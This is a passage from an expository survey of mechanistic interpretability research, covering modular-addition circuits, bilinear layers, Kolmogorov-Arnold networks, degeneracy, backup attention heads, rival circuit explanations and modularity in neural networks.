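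Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the smeared key in 2022, which lets one layer do this. Each head gets a single learned number $\alpha$, and its key at position $j$ becomes a mixture of two ordinary keys:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)k_{j-1}.$$

If $\sigma(\alpha)=0.1$, the key at "Lovelace" is 90% the key for "Ada". A head whose query matches "Ada" therefore attends to "Lovelace" and can copy it without relying on an earlier layer.

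The team wanted to know whether induction causes the sudden improvement early in training when language models become much better at using earlier text. Ordinary one-layer models don't show this improvement, but one-layer models with smeared keys did. The experiment was about how models learn, so it did not measure how easy they are to understand. Still, with smeared keys the circuit needs one head instead of two, and a person can read from $\alpha$ how much that head's keys draw on the previous token. However, each key mixes information from two tokens, so a strong match alone no longer shows which token the head responded to.

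## Does a more expressive component lead to a simpler algorithm?

When a component can do a needed operation directly, as with smeared keys, the network doesn't have to assemble that operation from many parts.

Modular addition is a convenient test. The network receives some numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. With $p=12$, 8 and 6 give 2, as on a clock. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) compared ReLU neurons with neurons that apply a sine. If $S$ is the sum of the inputs, two sine neurons are enough. One computes $\sin(2\pi S/p)$, and the other uses a bias of a quarter turn to compute $\cos(2\pi S/p)$. The output weights can combine these into

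$$\cos\frac{2\pi(S-c)}{p}$$

for each candidate answer $c$, and this is largest for the right one. The same two neurons work for any number of inputs. A ReLU network without biases needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add $m$ numbers, which is 83 for a thousand numbers and $p=10$.

Trained sine networks were also more accurate than matching ReLU networks, and stayed accurate on sums much longer than those in training. These accuracy results don't establish whether training produces the two-neuron solution, or whether the trained networks are easier to understand.

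### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked inside trained networks that add two numbers with $p=59$. The networks were mostly one-layer transformers. They often learned to represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle,

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing of the points. The team found two ways to get from these points to the answer.

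The first, which they call the Clock, adds the two angles. It uses the identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The score of candidate $c$ is then $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This algorithm has to multiply numbers that depend on $a$ by numbers that depend on $b$. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies values by attention weights and computes both from the inputs.

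The second algorithm, the Pizza, averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, so their average lies in the direction of 60°, which is half the angle of their sum, 4. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their average lies at 240°, on the opposite side of the centre. The network must therefore double the angle and treat opposite directions alike. It can do both approximately with absolute values:

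$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t.$$

The left side always has the right sign and is between 71% and 100% of the right side. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, since $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The score of candidate $c$ is roughly

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is that the Pizza's output is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Networks therefore use several circles with different spacings, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when only one of its circles was kept, and 91.4% with three. A Clock network got all of them right with three circles. In another Pizza network, one circle alone used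 44 hidden neurons.

So far this fits the idea that a direct operation saves work, but a network's width also affects which algorithm it learns. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention weights with constant ones, which can't multiply anything. At a fixed width, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched, and the researchers even found a Pizza in a very wide network with fully ordinary attention. They suggest that width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because attention still gives each pair of positions a single weight. Adding neurons can therefore lead a network away from the more direct algorithm.

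Both descriptions also leave out most of the trained networks. The team counted only 34% of the one-layer transformers as having roughly circular embeddings, and between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock does not arise in practice. They looked at what each neuron receives before its ReLU, and found that it is close to

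$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R).$$

If the two phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal, the neuron's input depends only on $E_a+E_b$, as in the Pizza. In a pure Clock, the neurons would instead receive $\cos(w(a+b)+\phi)$, with the multiplication already done. In the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the team found that two directions explained more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency $k$, and that the points filled a disc, as in the Pizza network.

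They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Networks with ordinary and constant attention had very similar phases. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, learned unequal phases. Their neurons responded about equally strongly to all pairs, so these networks largely avoided the Pizza's weakness. Separate access to $a$ and $b$ was enough for this, even without attention.

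Their results still show a difference between the two kinds of attention. In a Pizza, a small change to $a$'s embedding affects the output in the same way as the same change to $b$'s, and in a Clock it generally doesn't. On this measure, the statistical distance between networks with ordinary and constant attention was 0.78, more than half the 1.35 between networks that add the embeddings and networks that keep them apart. The team also found a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks whose inputs contained a product term, and concluded that these networks use attention as a weak form of multiplication. So the two kinds of network share most of their geometry, and the ones with ordinary attention multiply only somewhat more, which suggests that a network given a suitable operation won't necessarily rely on it.

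Other kinds of freedom simplified the solution more clearly. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe all these networks as combining several frequencies, each of which narrows down the possible answers. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings uses every frequency (29 for $p=59$). With learned embeddings or a second hidden layer, it uses only a handful, and the number grows roughly with the logarithm of $p$. The researchers don't know why this happens. Neurons in wider layers also came closer to having a single frequency each.

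A network's width seems to affect whether its neurons each settle on a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that this need not happen in a network with only one neuron. An earlier proof that it does happen assumes at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, which is 232 for $p=59$.

### Layers that multiply

Attention offers multiplication as a by-product, but the gated MLPs in many current language models multiply by design. Their hidden values are

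$$(Wx)\odot\sigma(Vx),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) show that people can then analyse the layer from its weights, without running it on any data.

Each hidden neuron $a$ computes $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are rows of $W$ and $V$. Suppose an output adds up the neurons with weights $u_a$. It then equals

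$$x^\top Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_a \frac{u_a}{2}\left(w_av_a^\top+v_aw_a^\top\right).$$

The entries of $Q$ give the contribution of every pair of inputs to this output. Stacking the matrices for all outputs gives a three-dimensional table, or tensor, that describes the whole layer exactly. Because $Q$ is symmetric, we can also split it into perpendicular directions $e_i$ of length one (its eigenvectors), each with a strength $\lambda_i$ (its eigenvalue):

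$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

For example, a neuron that computes $x_1x_2$ has eigenvalues $\frac12$ and $-\frac12$, with eigenvectors along $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, so $x_1x_2 = \frac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \frac14(x_1-x_2)^2$. Chan's four-neuron network learned to approximate this identity, but here it is exact and follows from the weights. A bilinear layer that receives both embeddings separately can also carry out the Clock's multiplication exactly, with four neurons per circle.

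With $\sigma$ in place, there is no fixed table of pairs, because the effect of one input depends on how the others change the gate's value. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that we can still stack the three weight matrices of such a layer, but the stack doesn't describe what the layer computes. So the bilinear layer is more expressive than a ReLU layer in that each neuron can multiply, but it is easier to analyse than a standard gated layer because multiplication is its only nonlinearity.

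Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the strongest eigenvectors looked like pieces of the digit. For example, two of the eigenvectors for 5 detected its top stroke in different positions. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and generally more similar in larger models. But when the model was trained without added noise, the eigenvectors picked up stray pixels near the edge of the image. The researchers used these to construct patterns that made the model misclassify digits.

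They also retrained a bilinear version of a model from an interpretability contest. The model classified images by whether they resembled a secret target or the target's negative. A single eigenvector revealed the target without any knowledge of the training data or the task.

The results for language models are more tentative. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, the team found a circuit that reverses sentiment after words like "not". A feature that promotes positive words became active when a negation word occurred together with a feature for negative sentiment, and neither was enough alone. The team says it cherry-picked this example.

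More systematically, they used the top two eigenvectors to predict the activations of sparse autoencoder features in three language models. For most features, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was above 0.75. However, a correlation of 0.75 explains only about 56% of the variance, and they calculated it only where the feature was active, so it doesn't count cases where the eigenvectors wrongly predict activity. The method also needs meaningful output directions. In a deep model these come from a sparse autoencoder, so the method still requires data, and an eigenvector may still combine unrelated things.

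Bilinear models reached the same loss as standard gated ones when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. The main obstacle is that most deployed models have nonlinear gates, so using a bilinear one usually means training a new model. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the same algebra to a language model's activations instead. It finds that many structures there involve several directions, so a single eigenvector will often be too simple to describe them.

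Exact algebra is already useful for comparing models. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (*When Are Two Networks the Same?*, 2026) use the weights to calculate how similar the functions of two networks of this kind are, even if their neurons differ. They trained an image model to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. Comparing the model before and after this training revealed the change and which digit it affected, while comparisons on ordinary images missed the change. Detecting a change this way requires an earlier version of the model and is easier than explaining the change.

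### A learned curve on every connection

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, the learned curves on the connections, $\phi_{ji}$, do all the nonlinear work, and a unit only adds up the results:

$$y_j=\sum_i\phi_{ji}(x_i).$$

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from sums and functions of one variable. Those one-variable functions need not be smooth, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be readable. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) credits Liu and colleagues with the modern version, which stacks many layers of these sums and functions and is only loosely inspired by the theorem.

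The case for legibility is easiest to see with a short formula. For positive numbers,

$$xy=e^{\log x+\log y},$$

so a network can multiply with three curves, two logarithms and an exponential. Someone could plot the curves, recognise them and write down the formula. A ReLU network would have to approximate the product with many straight pieces, and no single weight would have an obvious meaning.

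However, a small graph can contain many parameters. If each curve has eight adjustable coefficients, a layer with ten inputs and ten outputs has 800 parameters, instead of the 100 weights in an ordinary layer. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) argues that Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are essentially ordinary networks with more flexible activation functions. To compare the two fairly, it gives every neuron in its ordinary networks a separate adjustable function and counts the parameters of both designs.

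The new design does best when the task closely matches its components. In *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), it computed squares with an error of 0.17, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary network, and used less than 1% as much computation. This is weak evidence for a general advantage, because squaring a number takes exactly one curve.

On harder tasks the results are mixed. Sohail (2024) found in *On Training of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that these networks used parameters somewhat more efficiently but were less stable to train. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), ordinary networks were slightly but consistently more accurate, although the best Kolmogorov–Arnold network was much smaller and trained faster. The *Practitioner's Guide* reports that even studies that aim for fairness often contradict each other, and that the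 best type of curve depends on the equation.

As of 2026, the claim that more expressive components lead to simpler solutions is most convincing for small scientific problems that have a short formula in a few variables. Accuracy and parameter counts don't measure whether a person can read the result, and the advantage could disappear quickly as networks grow. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 curves. Each may be easy to plot, but a person would still have to work out what their sums represent.

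### What few parameters buy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, has released a collection of networks small enough to print on a page. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC has studied three networks for this task closely. Each reads the list one number at a time and updates its hidden neurons with

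$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t).$$

| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | incomplete |

By ARC's standard, an explanation should let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could by testing it on random lists with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, the explanation must also leave no more coincidences unexplained than training could have produced.

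The smallest network meets this standard because ARC could check every case. The difference between its two outputs is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions. In two of them, the network compares the numbers using weights that match to about one part in 2,000. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

This approach quickly becomes impractical. In the largest of the three networks, each of the 16 neurons can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to $2^{160}$ combinations. ARC instead looked for features and made sense of five neurons. For example, one tracks the largest number up to two steps ago, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. These are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. But most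 of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not find a clear role for them.

Having few parameters therefore makes exhaustive checking possible in the very smallest networks, and limits how many parts there are to examine. But it doesn't ensure that each part has a separate role, or even limit how complicated a function can be. Huang and Li point to a classic example with one adjustable number $a$, in which a whole number $x$ is labeled "plus" or "minus" according to the sign of $\sin(ax)$. For any $n$, there are $n$ whole numbers for which you can produce any pattern of labels by choosing $a$, so a single weight can hold an arbitrary lookup table for them.

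ARC also used the features it had found to build a network by hand. This network computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and gets 99% of lists right, but it has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16 and, with the same layout, room for 726 weights instead of 432. The version that people understand is larger, perhaps because 16 neurons are too few to represent each of these features clearly. We don't know whether training a network with 22 neurons would find the same solution.

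## When does spare freedom produce duplicates and rival explanations?

ARC's hand-built network used extra neurons to give each feature its own place. But a network with more freedom than its task needs can often compute the same function in many ways. Its behaviour then gives us no reason to prefer one account of its mechanism over another.

### The same function at every angle

Suppose a network has to store two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in two hidden units and then recover them. It could give each feature its own unit, but any rotation works just as well. At an angle $\theta$, the units hold

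$$h_1 = x_1\cos\theta - x_2\sin\theta,\qquad h_2 = x_1\sin\theta + x_2\cos\theta,$$

and the output layer can undo the rotation exactly:

$$x_1 = h_1\cos\theta + h_2\sin\theta,\qquad x_2 = h_2\cos\theta - h_1\sin\theta.$$

At 45 degrees, the units hold $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, as in the earlier example of polysemantic units without superposition. Training that only minimises the error doesn't favour 0 degrees. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, doesn't favour it either, because that sum is 4 at every angle.

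A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately rules out most rotations. Suppose the features are never negative, and we apply a ReLU to the hidden units. A 45-degree rotation maps the input $(0,1)$ to $(-0.71, 0.71)$, which the ReLU turns into $(0, 0.71)$. The input $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ also gives $(0, 0.71)$, so no output layer can distinguish the two. With no rotation, the ReLU changes nothing, and the network still works.

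However, the ReLU doesn't force each unit to represent one feature. If $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_1+x_2$, neither unit is ever negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the output layer can recover $x_2$ by subtraction. The ReLU restricts mixing only between units that it sets to zero on different inputs.

A sparsity penalty on $|h_1|+|h_2|$ can also break the tie. If one feature is active with value 1, the penalty is 1 at 0 degrees and 1.41 at 45. If both are active, it is 2 at 0 degrees and 1.41 at 45. For features that are independently on with probability $p$, the average penalty is $2p$ at 0 degrees and $\sqrt2\,p(2-p)$ at 45, so separate units have the lower penalty when $p<2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$. The penalty therefore favours readable units if features are sparse and mixed units if they are usually active together, though it can produce incidental polysemanticity even with sparse features. Weight-sparse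 training breaks the tie more directly, because each layer needs two nonzero weights at 0 degrees and four at 45.

### Free directions in weight space

Rotation is one example of degeneracy, meaning a change to a network's weights that leaves its behaviour the same. Another occurs in every attention head, where the value and output matrices affect the head's output only through their product, so many pairs of matrices are equivalent.

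Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that degeneracy hides a network's structure, because much of what we see in the weights is an arbitrary choice among equivalent settings. They draw on singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same function. The theory predicts that training is biased towards more degenerate solutions, so we should expect trained networks to have a lot of this freedom.

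They describe three sources of it. One is activations that depend on each other. Suppose $h_3=h_1+h_2$ on every training input. A neuron in the next layer that reads all three computes

$$w_1h_1+w_2h_2+w_3h_3=(w_1+w_3)h_1+(w_2+w_3)h_2,$$

so we can disconnect the third unit without changing anything. Another source is directions in a layer that have no effect on the output. The last is ReLU neurons that are always on or off together, like $x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ above. If ten neurons switch separately, we can normally only rescale each one, which gives ten free directions. If they switch together, we can also mix them, which gives up to 100.

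The team proves that we can turn some of this freedom into a simpler description. For every free direction that comes from dependent activations or synchronised neurons, we can rewrite the network so that at least one more pair of units in neighbouring layers doesn't interact. The proof covers plain ReLU networks with exact dependencies, but the dependencies in real networks are only approximate. The rewritten network is also guaranteed to match the original only on the training data, so it could behave differently on unusual inputs.

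Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a practical version of the idea in a companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*. They replaced each layer's units with new directions. Their method drops directions in which the activations hardly vary or which hardly affect the next layer, then rotates the rest to try to make interactions between layers as sparse as possible. They compared it with principal component analysis, which ranks directions only by how much the activations vary along them.

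In small image classifiers, the new directions had sparser interactions in every layer and all five training runs. In one network, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. The method also found a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles. Setting it to the average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports that interpretation.

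In transformers that did modular addition, interactions across attention were always sparser, but those across the MLP were sparser in only three of five runs. In GPT-2 Small, the gain in sparsity was slight and noisy, and the directions were no easier to interpret than principal components. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so its poor results on GPT-2 are weak evidence that badly chosen axes are not the main problem in language models. However, the method may also find poor axes.

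### Backup heads

Spare freedom can also produce parts that duplicate each other's work. Researchers often study this with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three reduces the right name's lead in score over the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads replace most of what the three contributed. Ablating all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each one alone.

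McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-weight language model recalling facts. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Some later MLPs normally lower the score of the most likely word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

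The model had backups even though its developers had not used dropout, a suspected cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which rewards having backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect.

Some of the compensation has causes other than duplicate parts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on general text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as repaired. They found repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between words. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalisation, which scales up what is left after a removal, as it may have done in Drori's pruned circuits.

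Because of this compensation, the three name-copying heads have a necessity score of only about 0.11, even though they matter in the intact model. A backup can be even harder to find, because removing it alone has no effect if it contributes nothing while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual parts in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from a part that never does anything.

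Their remedy is to ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and measure how much its effect grows. In GPT-2 Small, this ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the test depends on removing the right heads. It can only find backups for a circuit that researchers have already identified.

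### Do larger models have more backups?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that larger models repaired themselves less well on the same name task, although they have more room for duplicates. They compared six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, after removing heads that added 0.5 to the right name's lead. The other parts of the smallest model more than made up for the loss, while in the largest model about 0.38 of the 0.5 was still missing.

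Much of this difference comes from heads that lower the right name's lead. In the smallest model they lower it by about 1.1, but their effect weakens when the name-copying heads are removed, because they have less to respond to. In the largest model they lower it by only 0.2, so weakening them recovers little. The net response of the other heads is also smaller in the largest model. In a second experiment with more damage, it offset about 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9% in the largest.

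Large models still have backups. When the researchers stopped the main backup heads in the largest model from responding, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88. The backups may be spread across more heads in larger models. It took one head to cover 90% of the positive response in the model with a billion weights, but 34 in the model with 12 billion. The responses of so many heads may partly cancel each other out, but the researchers haven't tested this.

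This result comes from one simple task, with one training run of each model. Larger models also learn more, so they may not have more spare room for this task. The result is still evidence against a simple rule that bigger networks are better protected by duplicates. Having 34 weak backups is also worse than having one strong one for someone trying to list every part that could carry out a behaviour.

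### Counting explanations

Even an intact network can have several explanations that pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The team first listed every subset of the network that still gave all the right answers when run alone, and found 85 of these circuits. On average, they found about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places.

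As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because the smaller network's 10 connections have about a thousand subsets, while the larger network's 40 have about a trillion. The counts also overstate the variety, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two.

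Another experiment is more informative about spare freedom because it held the network width at three. In networks trained to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates increased, up to about four gates. When a network has to use its neurons for more tasks, there seem to be fewer ways to explain how it does each task.

Later studies reached different conclusions about how much this matters in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that behaviours in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights also have several valid circuits, but that these implement the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. The first study varied the inputs and the second varied reasonable choices in the analysis, so both could be right. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique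 and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Accepting only the smallest circuit sometimes rules out rival explanations, but not always. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied the name task in five models with GPT-2 Small's architecture that differed only in their random starting point. In each of them, exactly one pair of heads was enough. In GPT-2 Small itself, no pair was enough and the smallest circuit had three heads, so the task alone doesn't determine the circuit's size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

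Researchers also have to limit how they match an algorithm to a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Most studies allow only linear mappings, which may be reasonable, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing an algorithm's variable nonlinearly.

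We could also accept several explanations, as long as each predicts what the network will do and lets us control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view but don't commit to it. Accepting several makes sense if they agree on every input we care about, but that agreement is hard to check. For example, many of Drori's pruned pronoun circuits failed on a new kind of sentence.

### Splitting the weights by use

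The most direct answer to these problems is to divide up the network's weights according to which inputs need them. In the two-feature example at 45 degrees, we can write the first layer's weights as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part on the right matters only when $x_1$ is active, and the second only when $x_2$ is. Each part affects both hidden units, so someone who studied the units one at a time would miss the split. The same split works at every angle, so we don't need to know how training rotated the units. But it requires inputs where only one feature is active, because otherwise the network always needs both parts.

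Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, developed a method that searches for such parts. It treats all the weights as one long list $\theta$ and looks for components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ of the same length, with

$$\theta\approx P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C.$$

For each batch of inputs, the method does the following:

1. Use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
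2. Add up only the components that contribute most, and run the network with those weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this reduced network gives the same outputs as the original, while all the components together still add up to the original weights.
4. Penalise active components that involve more directions or more layers than necessary.

A circuit only has to reproduce the network's behaviour, but the components of a weight decomposition must also add up to the network's actual weights, which excludes many rival explanations. A component can also spread over several neurons, heads or layers, so the mechanism doesn't have to line up with any of them.

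The team tested this on three small networks where they knew the right answer. In the toy model of superposition, the method found one component for each feature, even though the features shared dimensions. In a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, it found one component for each function, and it still did so when the functions were spread over several layers. However, the method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings.

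### Splitting a language model's weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire scaled up the approach. To save memory, they split each weight matrix separately into subcomponents that each read one direction and write one direction. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1.

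The main change is a stricter test. The output should stay the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is on, off or partly on, not just when all of them are off. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the stricter test counts both as important. The method tries random combinations and also searches for the ones that change the output most.

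The strict test also discourages the method from inventing duplicates. If the method split one real mechanism into ten specialised copies and marked only one as important on each input, switching on the other nine would make the output far too large. The team checked this by varying the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the number in their main experiment, and the number in use stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders (separate networks that imitate an MLP with a few active features at a time) used more features when more were available, and many of the additional ones were narrower versions of existing features.

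The model has four layers and 67 million weights. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available, and an average of 205 of these were important at any one token. Many are easy to describe, such as one in an attention layer that responds to words like "and", "or" and "but". Most of the subcomponents that help decide where attention goes have weights in every head of their layer, which suggests that single heads are often the wrong unit to study. The team also used the subcomponents to edit the model's weights and change how it predicts emoticons.

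But the description leaves out much of what the model does. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. In the strict test, the model still produced text that made some sense after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, but after 160 steps its predictions bore almost no relation to the original's. The researchers don't think a correct decomposition should survive every such attack, so it is unclear how much of this is a failure.

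Perfect backups would remain a problem even for an ideal version of this method. If either of two parts can do a job alone, we could mark either one as important and the other as unnecessary, and both answers would pass the test. The method can undo a rotation because each feature is sometimes active without the other, but no input shows which of two perfect backups is the real mechanism.

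## Do separate modules form by themselves, or must training impose them?

Backups and rival explanations would be less of a problem in a network whose modules each had one job, because a person could study the modules one at a time. A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. It has functional modularity if groups of its neurons each do a separate job.

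Separation in a network's connections and division of labour among its neurons don't guarantee each other. A network could have two groups of neurons joined by a single connection, with both groups seeing the same two handwritten digits. The groups are almost separate networks, but each could recognise both digits, so there may be no division of labour. In another network, one group could recognise the left digit and the other the right, while thousands of connections carry results between them, so a diagram of the connections would look like a single group.

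### Clusters in ordinary networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. An algorithm then divided the neurons into $k$ clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and computed

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)},$$

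where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave cluster $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all links at its neurons. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of link strength that leaves a cluster.

A few large weights can produce clusters by chance, so the team also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks. In one experiment, they trained networks on handwritten digits, set 90% of the weights to zero and looked for ten clusters. About 71% of link strength was between clusters, compared with 74% after shuffling. With dropout during training, it was 67%, again compared with 74%. All 20 of these networks were more clustered than all 320 of their shuffled versions.

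The effect is real but small, since about two thirds of the link strength crosses a boundary even in the better case. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". It also reports that only one in ten networks trained on small colour photographs was more modular than all of its shuffled versions.

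The team suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two digits side by side in each image. In one dataset the two digits were the same, and in the other the network had to add two unrelated digits, which favors processing the halves separately. Networks trained on the second dataset were more clustered relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but not in absolute terms. The team did not check what any cluster did.

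### The same sum, learned twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from jobs instead of connections. They looked for the weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task, as follows:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Give each weight a switch that is either on or off, with a learned probability that starts at 0.9.
3. Train the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty for leaving them on.
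4. Keep the weights whose switches end up more likely on than off. This set is the weight mask for that part.

A mask can reveal modules that a clustering of neurons would miss, because two jobs can use the same neurons but different weights.

In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers and output the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which to perform. The masks, which mark the weights used for each operation, overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the network had partly separated the two operations. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, an ordinary feedforward network tended to perform it even when the input specified the other. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its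 two operations were probably less separate.

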